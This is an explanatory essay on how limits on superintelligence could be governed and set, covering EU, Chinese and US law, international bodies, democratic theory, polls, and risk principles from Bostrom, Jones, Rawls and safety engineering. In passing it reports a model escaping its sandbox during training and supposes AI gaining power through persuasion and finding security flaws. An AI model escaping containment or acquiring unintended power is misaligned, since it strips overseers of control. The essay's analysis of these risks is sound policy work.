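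The European Union has the legal power to take a model off its market. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It can also change the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. But the Act governs what companies sell in Europe, so the Commission has little power over a company that trains a model in Texas and only uses it internally. Recursive self-improvement would happen during that kind of internal use.

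In China, rules from 2023 require a company to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before it offers most chatbots to the public. These rules are mainly about what a chatbot may say, but the government could use the same power to block a model because of its capabilities. Internationally, China has argued that AI should not be reserved for a few rich countries, and in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai.

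Elections give a government authority over its own citizens, but superintelligence would also affect people in other countries. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States. If Congress decided that a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe was worth taking, the other 96% would be exposed to that risk without having had a vote. Even if the whole European Union took part in the decision, just over 90% of the world's people would still be left out. The Chinese government doesn't hold competitive elections, so it can't claim this kind of authority even over its own citizens.

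### Why it matters who defines the word

Any law about superintelligence also has to define it, and the US government has made this harder. Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, reported on 22 September that Trump had told the United Nations that US documents would call all AI "super intelligence". A week later, on the day of the accord, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with the new name. Trump thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out that the new name already had a different technical meaning.

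For now, "super intelligence" covers whatever federal law already defines as AI. The law firm Wiley quotes the definition in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). It includes any machine-based system, such as a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. Existing laws, contracts and regulations still use "AI", so Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, expects organisations to have to manage two vocabularies for the same systems.

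Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition to put before Congress. It is unclear whether Kratsios met the deadline, and any definition would change existing law only if Congress passed it.

The scope of a ban on superintelligence depends on how the ban defines it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would outlaw "artificial superintelligence", with up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. It defines the term as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Bostrom's much stricter definition requires a system to greatly exceed the best humans in practically every field.

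| System | Bostrom | Sanders and Casar | US order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | No | No | Yes |
| AI as good as a competent professional in most fields | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI far better than the best humans in nearly every field | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If Congress banned "superintelligence" and left the definition to the executive, officials could make the ban cover nearly all software that makes recommendations, or nothing that exists, without changing its wording. The bill avoids this by including its own definition, although courts could still disagree about what "a broad range" means. The renaming could also confuse the public, because people who hear that the government uses superintelligence to sort tax returns may wonder why anyone wants to prohibit it.

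### International bodies

In a 2023 essay, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they expected superintelligence to eventually need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. This new body would have authority over any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards, and restrict how companies used them. Companies would first adopt some of these rules voluntarily, and then individual countries would make them law. Projects below the threshold would need no licence. OpenAI also wanted the body to concentrate on existential risk and let each country decide matters such as what an AI is allowed to say.

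The IAEA's authority comes from the consent of states. Governments, not the agency, decided who may have nuclear weapons. Their Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five nuclear powers and prohibited the other members from acquiring such weapons. The IAEA checks that those other members comply, and can report any that don't to the UN Security Council, where the same five countries each have a veto.

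The United States and China are two of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and nearly all the companies building the most capable AI are in those two countries. An AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could inspect a data centre in Brazil and have the Council punish Brazil for cheating, but either the United States or China could veto any penalty against itself. The agency would have the least power where superintelligence is most likely to appear. The two governments would have to want the limit for their own reasons, as the United States and the Soviet Union wanted their missile treaties.

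By late 2026 the United Nations had created bodies to study and discuss AI, but none that could restrict it. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts, who summarise the evidence without recommending policies, and a regular dialogue between governments. When the Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, while the United States and one other country voted against. According to Wiley's summary of the renaming order, Kratsios told the Security Council in September that governments should avoid creating new international structures that could hold back innovation.

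Other governments have moved in the same direction. The 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which 28 governments signed at the first international AI summit, concentrated on safety. The declaration from the New Delhi summit instead emphasised "industry-led voluntary measures", according to the government technology site MeriTalk. An international agency with real authority now seems less likely than when OpenAI proposed one.

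### Everyone the decision affects

If companies, countries and treaties all leave people out, one might start by asking who should be included. The philosopher Robert Goodin addressed this question in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). A vote can't settle who is entitled to vote, because someone would first have to decide who could vote on that. Goodin thought the best answer was to include everyone whose interests the decision affects.

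The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it covers far more people than it seems to. Suppose the United States votes on whether to allow an AI system that would put millions of Indian office workers out of a job. If Americans allow it, the decision affects those workers, so they should have had a vote. If Americans forbid it, the workers keep their jobs and, on a narrow reading, the decision never affected them. Their right to vote would then depend on a result that nobody knows until the votes are counted. Goodin concluded that the principle has to cover everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. This means giving virtually everyone in the world a vote on virtually everything, since almost anything could be on the agenda.

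This conclusion is absurd for a decision about bus timetables but much less so for superintelligence, because people who want a limit are worried about outcomes that would reach everyone alive. The same reasoning extends to people not yet born, who would inherit either the benefits or the damage. Nobody can ask them what they want, so someone would have to speak for them, and they couldn't remove a representative who served them badly. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who can review public bodies' plans and make recommendations but can't veto anything.

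Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that being affected by a decision does not always entitle someone to a say in it. If four men propose to the same woman, her choice greatly affects all four, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. The example works because the choice concerns her own life and rejecting a suitor violates none of his rights. An AI company could use the same defence only if its models put nobody else in serious danger, and the companies themselves warn that their models could do so.

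A stronger objection is that nobody can enforce the principle. There is no world electorate, and a global vote would need the cooperation of governments that don't let their own citizens vote freely. Goodin recognised this difficulty and suggested that where people can't have a vote, those who harm them may owe them compensation. That could work for lost jobs, but not for a catastrophe that leaves no one alive to pay or receive it.

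### What the public has said

The Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 US adults in the week before 5 October 2025. It found that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% wanted it as fast as possible. In Britain, YouGov polled 2,344 adults in January 2025 for the campaign group ControlAI, and 60% supported outlawing AI smarter than humans.

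Both sponsors want limits on AI, and the wording of their questions matters. The 64% combines people who would lift a ban as soon as they saw proof of safety with people who would never lift it. "Proven safe" is also hard to oppose, since the question mentions no downside to waiting. When Gallup surveyed about 3,100 Americans in spring 2025, 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly. Because that question did mention a downside, the other results probably don't come only from leading questions. But people who accept slower progress might not accept a permanent limit, or one that China ignored.

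A larger sample doesn't help if it isn't representative. Before renaming AI, Trump asked his followers on the social network Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". Stanciuc reports that "super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and that the order renaming AI cites no other consultation. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error under half a percentage point, compared with about two points for the institute's sample of 2,000. But the voters were Trump followers who chose to take part, and they couldn't vote to keep the old name.

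Polls also record what people think before they have heard the arguments. Several AI companies have tried asking people in more depth. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to write rules for a chatbot. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The organisers turned the most widely supported statements into principles, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own, and used them to train an experimental model. Anthropic later added one of these principles, on respect for people with disabilities, to the rules for its commercial model Claude 3.

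In 2023, OpenAI promised to experiment with democratic ways of setting rules for AI, and it later gave ten teams $100,000 each to test them. Many teams found that people changed their opinions often, sometimes from one day to the next. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use one consultation to set a limit that lasts for years, although opinions that change after a discussion may be better informed.

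These experiments show that ordinary people can write usable rules for a chatbot. They provide little evidence about whether the same methods could set a limit on capability, because the companies chose the subject, did not ask participants how capable AI should become, and kept the right to ignore their answers.

An assembly chosen by lottery could take up that question. If organisers drew 1,000 people at random from around the world, about 180 would come from India, 170 from China and 40 from the United States. The 2021 Global Assembly on the climate crisis selected 100 people this way, and they met online with interpreters. They had no power over any government, but they represented the people the decision would affect more closely than any parliament does.

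### What experts can and can't decide

Most people drawn in such a lottery would never have heard of pretraining loss. The political philosopher Jason Brennan argued in *Against Democracy* (2016) that people have a right to competent decisions, much as a defendant has a right to a competent jury. If ignorant voters put others in danger, Brennan thinks, giving them all an equal say may be unjust. A worldwide vote on a technical threshold seems a good example of such a case.

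David Estlund gave the best-known reply in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He accepts that some people know better than others, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. He asks the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know what a patient should eat, but the patient doesn't have to obey. Estlund argues that power over others needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept, and that reasonable people disagree about who the experts are.

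Choosing a panel of experts to set a limit on AI would be difficult in practice. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, but they have disagreed for years about whether AI could destroy humanity. Whoever chose between a panel that shared Hinton's view and one that shared LeCun's would in effect choose the limit. Many of the other people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that a limit would restrict.

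Estlund thinks people can have a duty to obey someone they never chose. After a plane crash, for example, a flight attendant organising help for the injured can tell an able passenger what to do, and the passenger would be wrong to refuse. By similar reasoning, a small technical body might be entitled to stop a training run for a few days if a model was escaping from its sandbox. This wouldn't justify letting the same body set a permanent limit, since there would be time to consult everyone else.

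Experts have a stronger claim to authority when they are asked only to establish facts, but even that can go wrong. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, a major shareholder, used to depend on when OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any announcement that OpenAI had reached AGI, because Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue would then end. In April 2026 they changed the terms so that the payments run until 2030 regardless of technological progress, which removed the panel's main purpose.

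How much risk people should accept is a value judgment. Suppose 100 new models come up for approval and ten are dangerous. A loose test would block six dangerous models and five safe ones, while a strict test would block nine dangerous models and 30 safe ones. Experts can estimate these numbers, but they can't work out from them whether stopping three more dangerous models is worth losing another 25 safe ones. That depends on how bad a disaster would be, how much people would miss the safe models, and who would bear each loss.

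In Britain, the elected government sets the inflation target, currently 2%, and experts at the Bank of England choose the interest rate they think will meet it. Voters who dislike the target know whom to blame. For AI, a public body could likewise decide how much risk is acceptable, and technical experts could decide which models exceed it. But the government can set a numerical inflation target because statisticians agree well enough on how to measure inflation. Experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe range from near zero to near certainty, so a public body that set the acceptable risk at one in a million would still have to decide whose estimate to use.

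## Principles for deciding where a limit should lie

Philosophers, economists and safety engineers have worked out several principles for deciding how much danger to accept. We can treat each as a rule for setting a limit from certain facts, then check whether anyone has those facts and whether the limit makes sense.

### Precaution

A common precautionary rule is that we shouldn't risk a catastrophe if we can avoid it fairly cheaply, even if nobody knows how likely it is. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner gave a careful version, based on a rule that John Rawls had used called maximin. Under maximin, people compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This is usually a poor way to decide, since anyone who always followed it would never cross a road. Gardiner thought it was reasonable when people are in the following position:

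- They have little or no reliable information about probabilities.
- The cautious option guarantees them an acceptable result, and they care little about gains beyond it.
- The other options could lead to an outcome they couldn't accept.

As Hopster explains, Gardiner also restricted the principle to realistic outcomes, so that people don't have to guard against every disaster someone can imagine.

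Superintelligence fits most of this description, since nobody has a reliable estimate of the danger and the worst outcome is extinction. The second condition is doubtful. A healthy 30-year-old in a rich country could do without superintelligence for ten years, but someone with an incurable cancer would care a great deal about the gains. So Gardiner's principle supports a short delay much better than a long one.

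In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A regulator that tests a new drug for years protects people from its side effects, but others die waiting for it. A ban on superintelligence might push the work into a secret military project, or leave people without a defence against an engineered pandemic. If allowing superintelligence and banning it could both end in extinction, maximin doesn't favour either. Gardiner's realism condition helps only if one of these disasters is much less realistic than the other.

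Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, argue that real decisions rarely resemble Rawls's imagined case of a single chooser facing two well-defined options. Climate policy involves many governments, and nobody knows in detail how a carbon-free energy system would work. A ban on building superintelligence is just as poorly defined until someone specifies which chips it covers, who inspects them and what the penalties are.

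Precaution therefore works best as a temporary limit that people relax as evidence comes in. OpenAI did this in 2019 when it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the worry behind that decision misplaced in retrospect, but credits it with leading the company to its strategy of releasing AI in steps. The GPT-2 delay did very little harm, but delaying superintelligence could do far more.

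### The price of a year's delay

The expected-value rule takes losses like this into account. It multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies it to people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because about 170,000 people already die every day. That is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's 8.3 billion people.

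If superintelligence would end all death, a year's delay costs those 62 million lives. It is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. For example, cutting the risk from 10% to 9% saves 83 million lives on average. (The break-even is a little lower when the risk is high, because some of the people who die waiting would have died in the catastrophe anyway.)

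The result depends heavily on what superintelligence would achieve and whose lives count:

| Assumption | How much a year's delay must cut the risk |
|---|---|
| It ends all death, and only people alive now count | 0.75 points |
| It prevents half of all deaths | 0.37 points |
| It adds only ten years to each life | 0.15 points |
| It ends all death, and people born in the next 1,000 years also count | 0.04 points |
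| Everyone who could ever live counts | Less than 0.0000001 points |

The third row counts years of life, assuming that people would otherwise live another 40 years on average. The fourth assumes that births continue at about 130 million a year.

The last row comes from Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*. If people could settle the surrounding galaxies, every second of delay would waste the potential for more than ten trillion lives. Bostrom still put safety before speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and extinction would waste all of that time. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so he concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

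Waiting has its own risks, though. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against other threats to humanity that accumulate during a delay. If nuclear war and engineered pandemics together carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and superintelligence would remove that risk, then a year's delay is justified only if it cuts the AI risk by more than 0.1 percentage points, even if all future people count. The post concludes that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational.

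Calculation can't settle whether to count people who might never exist. If we don't count them, extinction is bad only for the people it kills. But almost any large policy changes who meets whom and therefore who is born, so on a strict version of this view, burying leaky nuclear waste wrongs nobody born centuries later. If we count every possible life equally, people alive now hardly matter in comparison. Most people probably hold a view in between, which would put the break-even point between the first and last rows.

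### How long to wait

In his simplest model, Bostrom compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people could expect to live about 1,400 more years, compared with 40 without it. If launching has a probability x of causing immediate extinction, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%.

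Few people would accept anything like that risk. As Bostrom notes, few would even flip a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. His later models therefore give less weight to distant years and to years added to an already long life.

Another of his models asks when to launch. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ the rate after it, and suppose safety research reduces the risk at a steady rate r. Bostrom's solution amounts to launching once the chance of catastrophe has fallen to

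P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% and m₁ at 0.07%. If safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, P is about 19%, and a world that starts at 20% risk should wait eight months. If research halves the risk each year, P is about 3%, and the same world should wait two and a half years. If research removes only 1% a year, that world should launch at once, because waiting would reduce the risk so little.

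The 2.5% annual death rate overstates the harm of short delays, and this simplification explains much of why the model's recommended wait is so short. The rate matches an average of 40 remaining years of life, but most of those deaths are decades away, and only about 0.75% of people die in a year now. With that lower rate, P falls from 19% to 6%, and the wait grows from eight months to roughly a decade. These new figures are approximate because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

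The best time to launch also differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07% chance of dying in the next year, so by this reasoning they should accept a year's delay if it cuts the risk from launching by at least 0.07 percentage points. An 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying would need a cut of about 5 points.

Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He argues that developers should reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers learn most from studying the actual system. On this view, a cap that stopped AI well short of superintelligence would come too early. But a system may be dangerous before it is deployed, as OpenAI found when a model escaped its sandbox during training. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.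 A reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* defends counting only existing people, on the grounds that this is one component of a fuller moral view and can be studied separately before it is combined with the others.

### How much wealth is worth

Jones (2023), an economist at Stanford, also uses expected value in *The A.I. Dilemma*, but starts with economic growth. The paper shows that the acceptable risk depends mainly on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being can grow without limit. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being has a maximum.

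Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. When γ is 2, this puts well-being today at 6 on a scale where infinite consumption would score only 7. Moving from 6 to 7 justifies at most a one in seven chance of losing everything. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually provide half that gain anyway, so the highest acceptable risk is one in fourteen, or about 7%.

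The table gives the highest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting for three kinds of benefit:

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer life raises the acceptable risk so much because it doesn't lose value the way extra consumption does. A rich person gains little from a tenth car but may gain a lot from another century of life. Jones also points out that people in poor countries, who have more to gain from extra consumption, would reasonably accept more risk than people in rich ones.

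In this model, caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. Without medical gains, lowering the discount on future years reduces the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2. With a halved death rate, the same change raises it to 91%. This result depends on adding up well-being across everyone alive. If people live twice as long and births don't change, the population eventually doubles, so even a 50% risk of extinction can break even. The 91% is therefore doubtful if a larger population isn't automatically better.

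Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think extinction is worse, which would lower all of these numbers. The model also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer.

### Thresholds from nuclear power and aviation

Safety regulators usually start from a level of risk they consider acceptable, without first valuing the benefits. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set the goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident. Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of accidental death each year, so a plant should add no more than a one in two million chance per year.

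Aviation regulators based their limits on system failures on the accident record. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million hours of flight, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident from system failures per ten million hours. They assumed an aircraft had about a hundred possible failures that could destroy it, and therefore allowed each to happen at most once in a billion hours.

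Applying the nuclear goal to superintelligence would allow a one in two million chance of extinction each year. The expected-value rule is far more permissive, because under it a year's delay would not be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by less than 0.75 percentage points, 15,000 times as much. The rules disagree because the nuclear goal leaves out the benefit neighbours get from the plant's electricity, whereas the expected-value rule includes every life that superintelligence might save.

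Some thresholds get stricter as the number of possible deaths grows. A Dutch guideline for chemical plants limited the yearly chance of an accident to one in 100,000 if it would kill ten people, and to one in ten million if it would kill a hundred. Extending this rule to 8.3 billion deaths gives a limit below one in 10²², and nobody could ever demonstrate that a risk is that low.

Nobody can measure even a one-in-two-million risk for AI. Nuclear engineers calculate the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps and valves, and can check their answer against actual accidents. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five cores melted in the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, considerably worse than the one in 10,000 that US regulators use as a guide. AI has no comparable record. To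 show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, testers need about 30,000 attempts without a failure, and they can't run even one test that risks extinction.

Aviation offers a better model. Regulators require more rigorous development and checking of flight software the more harm an error could do, rather than trying to estimate the probability of an error. They also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can destroy an aircraft. An equivalent rule for AI would require that no failure of a single monitor, company or official could cause a catastrophe. Such rules work only if someone independent judges how serious each failure could be. Boeing underestimated the danger of a flight-control program on its 737 MAX that relied on a single sensor, and 346 people died in two crashes.

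### Fair terms

A risk can be small on average and still be unfair if some people take the gains and others bear the danger. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls proposed that people choose the rules of society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be. Behind the veil, you wouldn't know whether you own shares in an AI company, are dying of heart disease in Lagos or have just started university, so you couldn't favour a limit just because it suits you.

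The veil of ignorance doesn't settle which limit to choose. For example, a limit might leave everyone with a well-being of 70 out of 100, while lifting it would raise nine people in ten to 95 and drop the tenth to 20. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people behind the veil should assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the highest average. They would then lift the limit, because the average would rise from 70 to 87.5. Rawls thought they should protect whoever ends up worst off, so they would keep the limit.

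Rawls's rule doesn't always favour caution. The worst-off people today include many who will die soon without better medicine. Bostrom argues that giving them priority favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. This only follows if they would receive the benefits, and poor patients wouldn't if they couldn't afford the new treatments.

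Sharing the gains can resolve part of the disagreement. In the example, if each of the nine winners gave up 6 points and the tenth person received all 54, everyone would end up above 70 and both rules would favour lifting the limit. Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn made sharing one of their criteria for AI policy in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), arguing that everyone should get a share of the benefits because everyone alive would be exposed to the risk of superintelligence, whether or not they agreed to it. They also wanted policy to satisfy many different values wherever this would take only a tiny part of a much richer world's resources.

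If superintelligence made the world economy a thousand times larger, dividing just 1% of it equally would give every person ten times today's average income. But by Jones's reasoning, most of the value of a large fortune comes from its first part, so a share that arrived too late, or that a company could cancel once it was powerful enough, would be poor compensation for a real risk of death. These criteria don't determine a specific limit, but they do imply that people who will receive nothing have no reason to accept any extra risk.

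### Human control

All of these principles would allow a superintelligence that was certain to be safe and whose benefits everyone shared, but the principle of human control might not. OpenAI gives people's control of the future as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit its capability relative to people. Constantin quotes Altman and Brockman as saying they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender that control.

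The argument holds even if the AI is perfectly aligned, meaning that its goals are exactly the ones we intend. To control a system, people have to notice when it is doing something they would reject, and be able to stop it. If it proposes a 250,000-page plan for the economy that nobody can follow, they can approve or refuse the plan, but they can't tell which they should do. A good outcome then depends on the system being good rather than on human control.

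In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that people are unfree if someone else has unchecked power to interfere in their lives, even if that person never uses it. A slave with a kind master may do whatever he likes all day, but only as long as the master stays kind. By this standard, people living under a benevolent superintelligence that they couldn't overrule would not be free.

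Concern about domination supports a limit on AI's power more directly than a limit on its intelligence. A fairly stupid system in charge of every nuclear weapon would dominate people, while a brilliant one that only proves theorems in a sealed computer would not. But capability and power are hard to separate, because a system that is far better than anyone else at persuading people and finding security flaws could gain power that nobody meant to give it.

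Limits on AI can also lead to domination. If one government or company decides who may use the strongest systems, everyone else may be at its mercy. In *Our principles*, Altman warns of a related danger, a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence. Bostrom worries that the apparatus needed to enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism.

We already depend on experts we can't follow, but depending on a superintelligence could leave us with less control. Few patients could check a surgeon's decisions, and hardly anyone thinks surgery makes them unfree. A patient can still refuse the operation, ask another surgeon or sue, and other surgeons understand what the first one did. People as a group therefore keep control even though the individual patient understands very little. With a superintelligence, the only second opinion might come from another AI that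 shares its blind spots, as the Go programs did.

Control doesn't always require understanding. Mathematicians could rely on a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis without understanding why it works. A limit based on human control could therefore be high in mathematics and much lower in politics, where no program can check whether a plan is good. The limit could rise wherever people find better ways to check, refuse and reverse what AI does.

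### Evidence first, and the permanent ceiling

In practice, all of these principles favour requiring evidence of safety before a large step that would be hard to reverse. This is true even of expected value for people alive now, which weighs most heavily against delay. A month's delay for testing means losing about 5 million lives, or 0.06% of the population. If a new system has a 10% chance of causing extinction and the tests would catch half of the dangerous systems, testing lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, about 80 times the share of the population lost to the delay. With tests that effective, testing is worth a month's delay unless the starting risk is below about one in 800. Bostrom's model with safety tests similarly favours launching quickly when tests go well and waiting longer when they don't, though he stresses that testing only helps if decision-makers act on the results.

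The principles differ on whether a limit should ever be permanent. If only people alive now count, a permanent ceiling does no more harm than one that lasts until they have all died, but that harm is very great if they lose a cure for ageing. In Bostrom's timing model, never launching is best only when the risk starts extremely high and research barely lowers it. If all future people count, a delay of a million years does almost no harm, but a permanent ceiling could itself be a disaster. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom counts both extinction and anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential as existential catastrophes.

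The best argument for a very long-lasting ceiling combines precaution with Jones's results. If AI below the ceiling could already cure most diseases, the main remaining benefit of superintelligence might be greater wealth, which is worth little risk when γ is 2 or more. Bostrom partly agrees. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch if people became confident that medicine would soon slow age-related decline by 90% without superintelligence.

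Human control is the only one of these principles that could justify a permanent limit on a system everyone knew to be safe, because it doesn't depend on the risk of harm. Even so, a limit set relative to human ability would rise if people became more capable.

Setting a ceiling might be safer than not setting one, because people can lift a ceiling later but may never be able to undo superintelligence. Bostrom points out that a ceiling could still become permanent by accident. If the people in charge are usually neither very old nor very sick, each new group may have its own reasons to wait a few more decades. A law could counter this by making the ceiling expire unless each new legislature renewed it, but then a single careless legislature could let it lapse.
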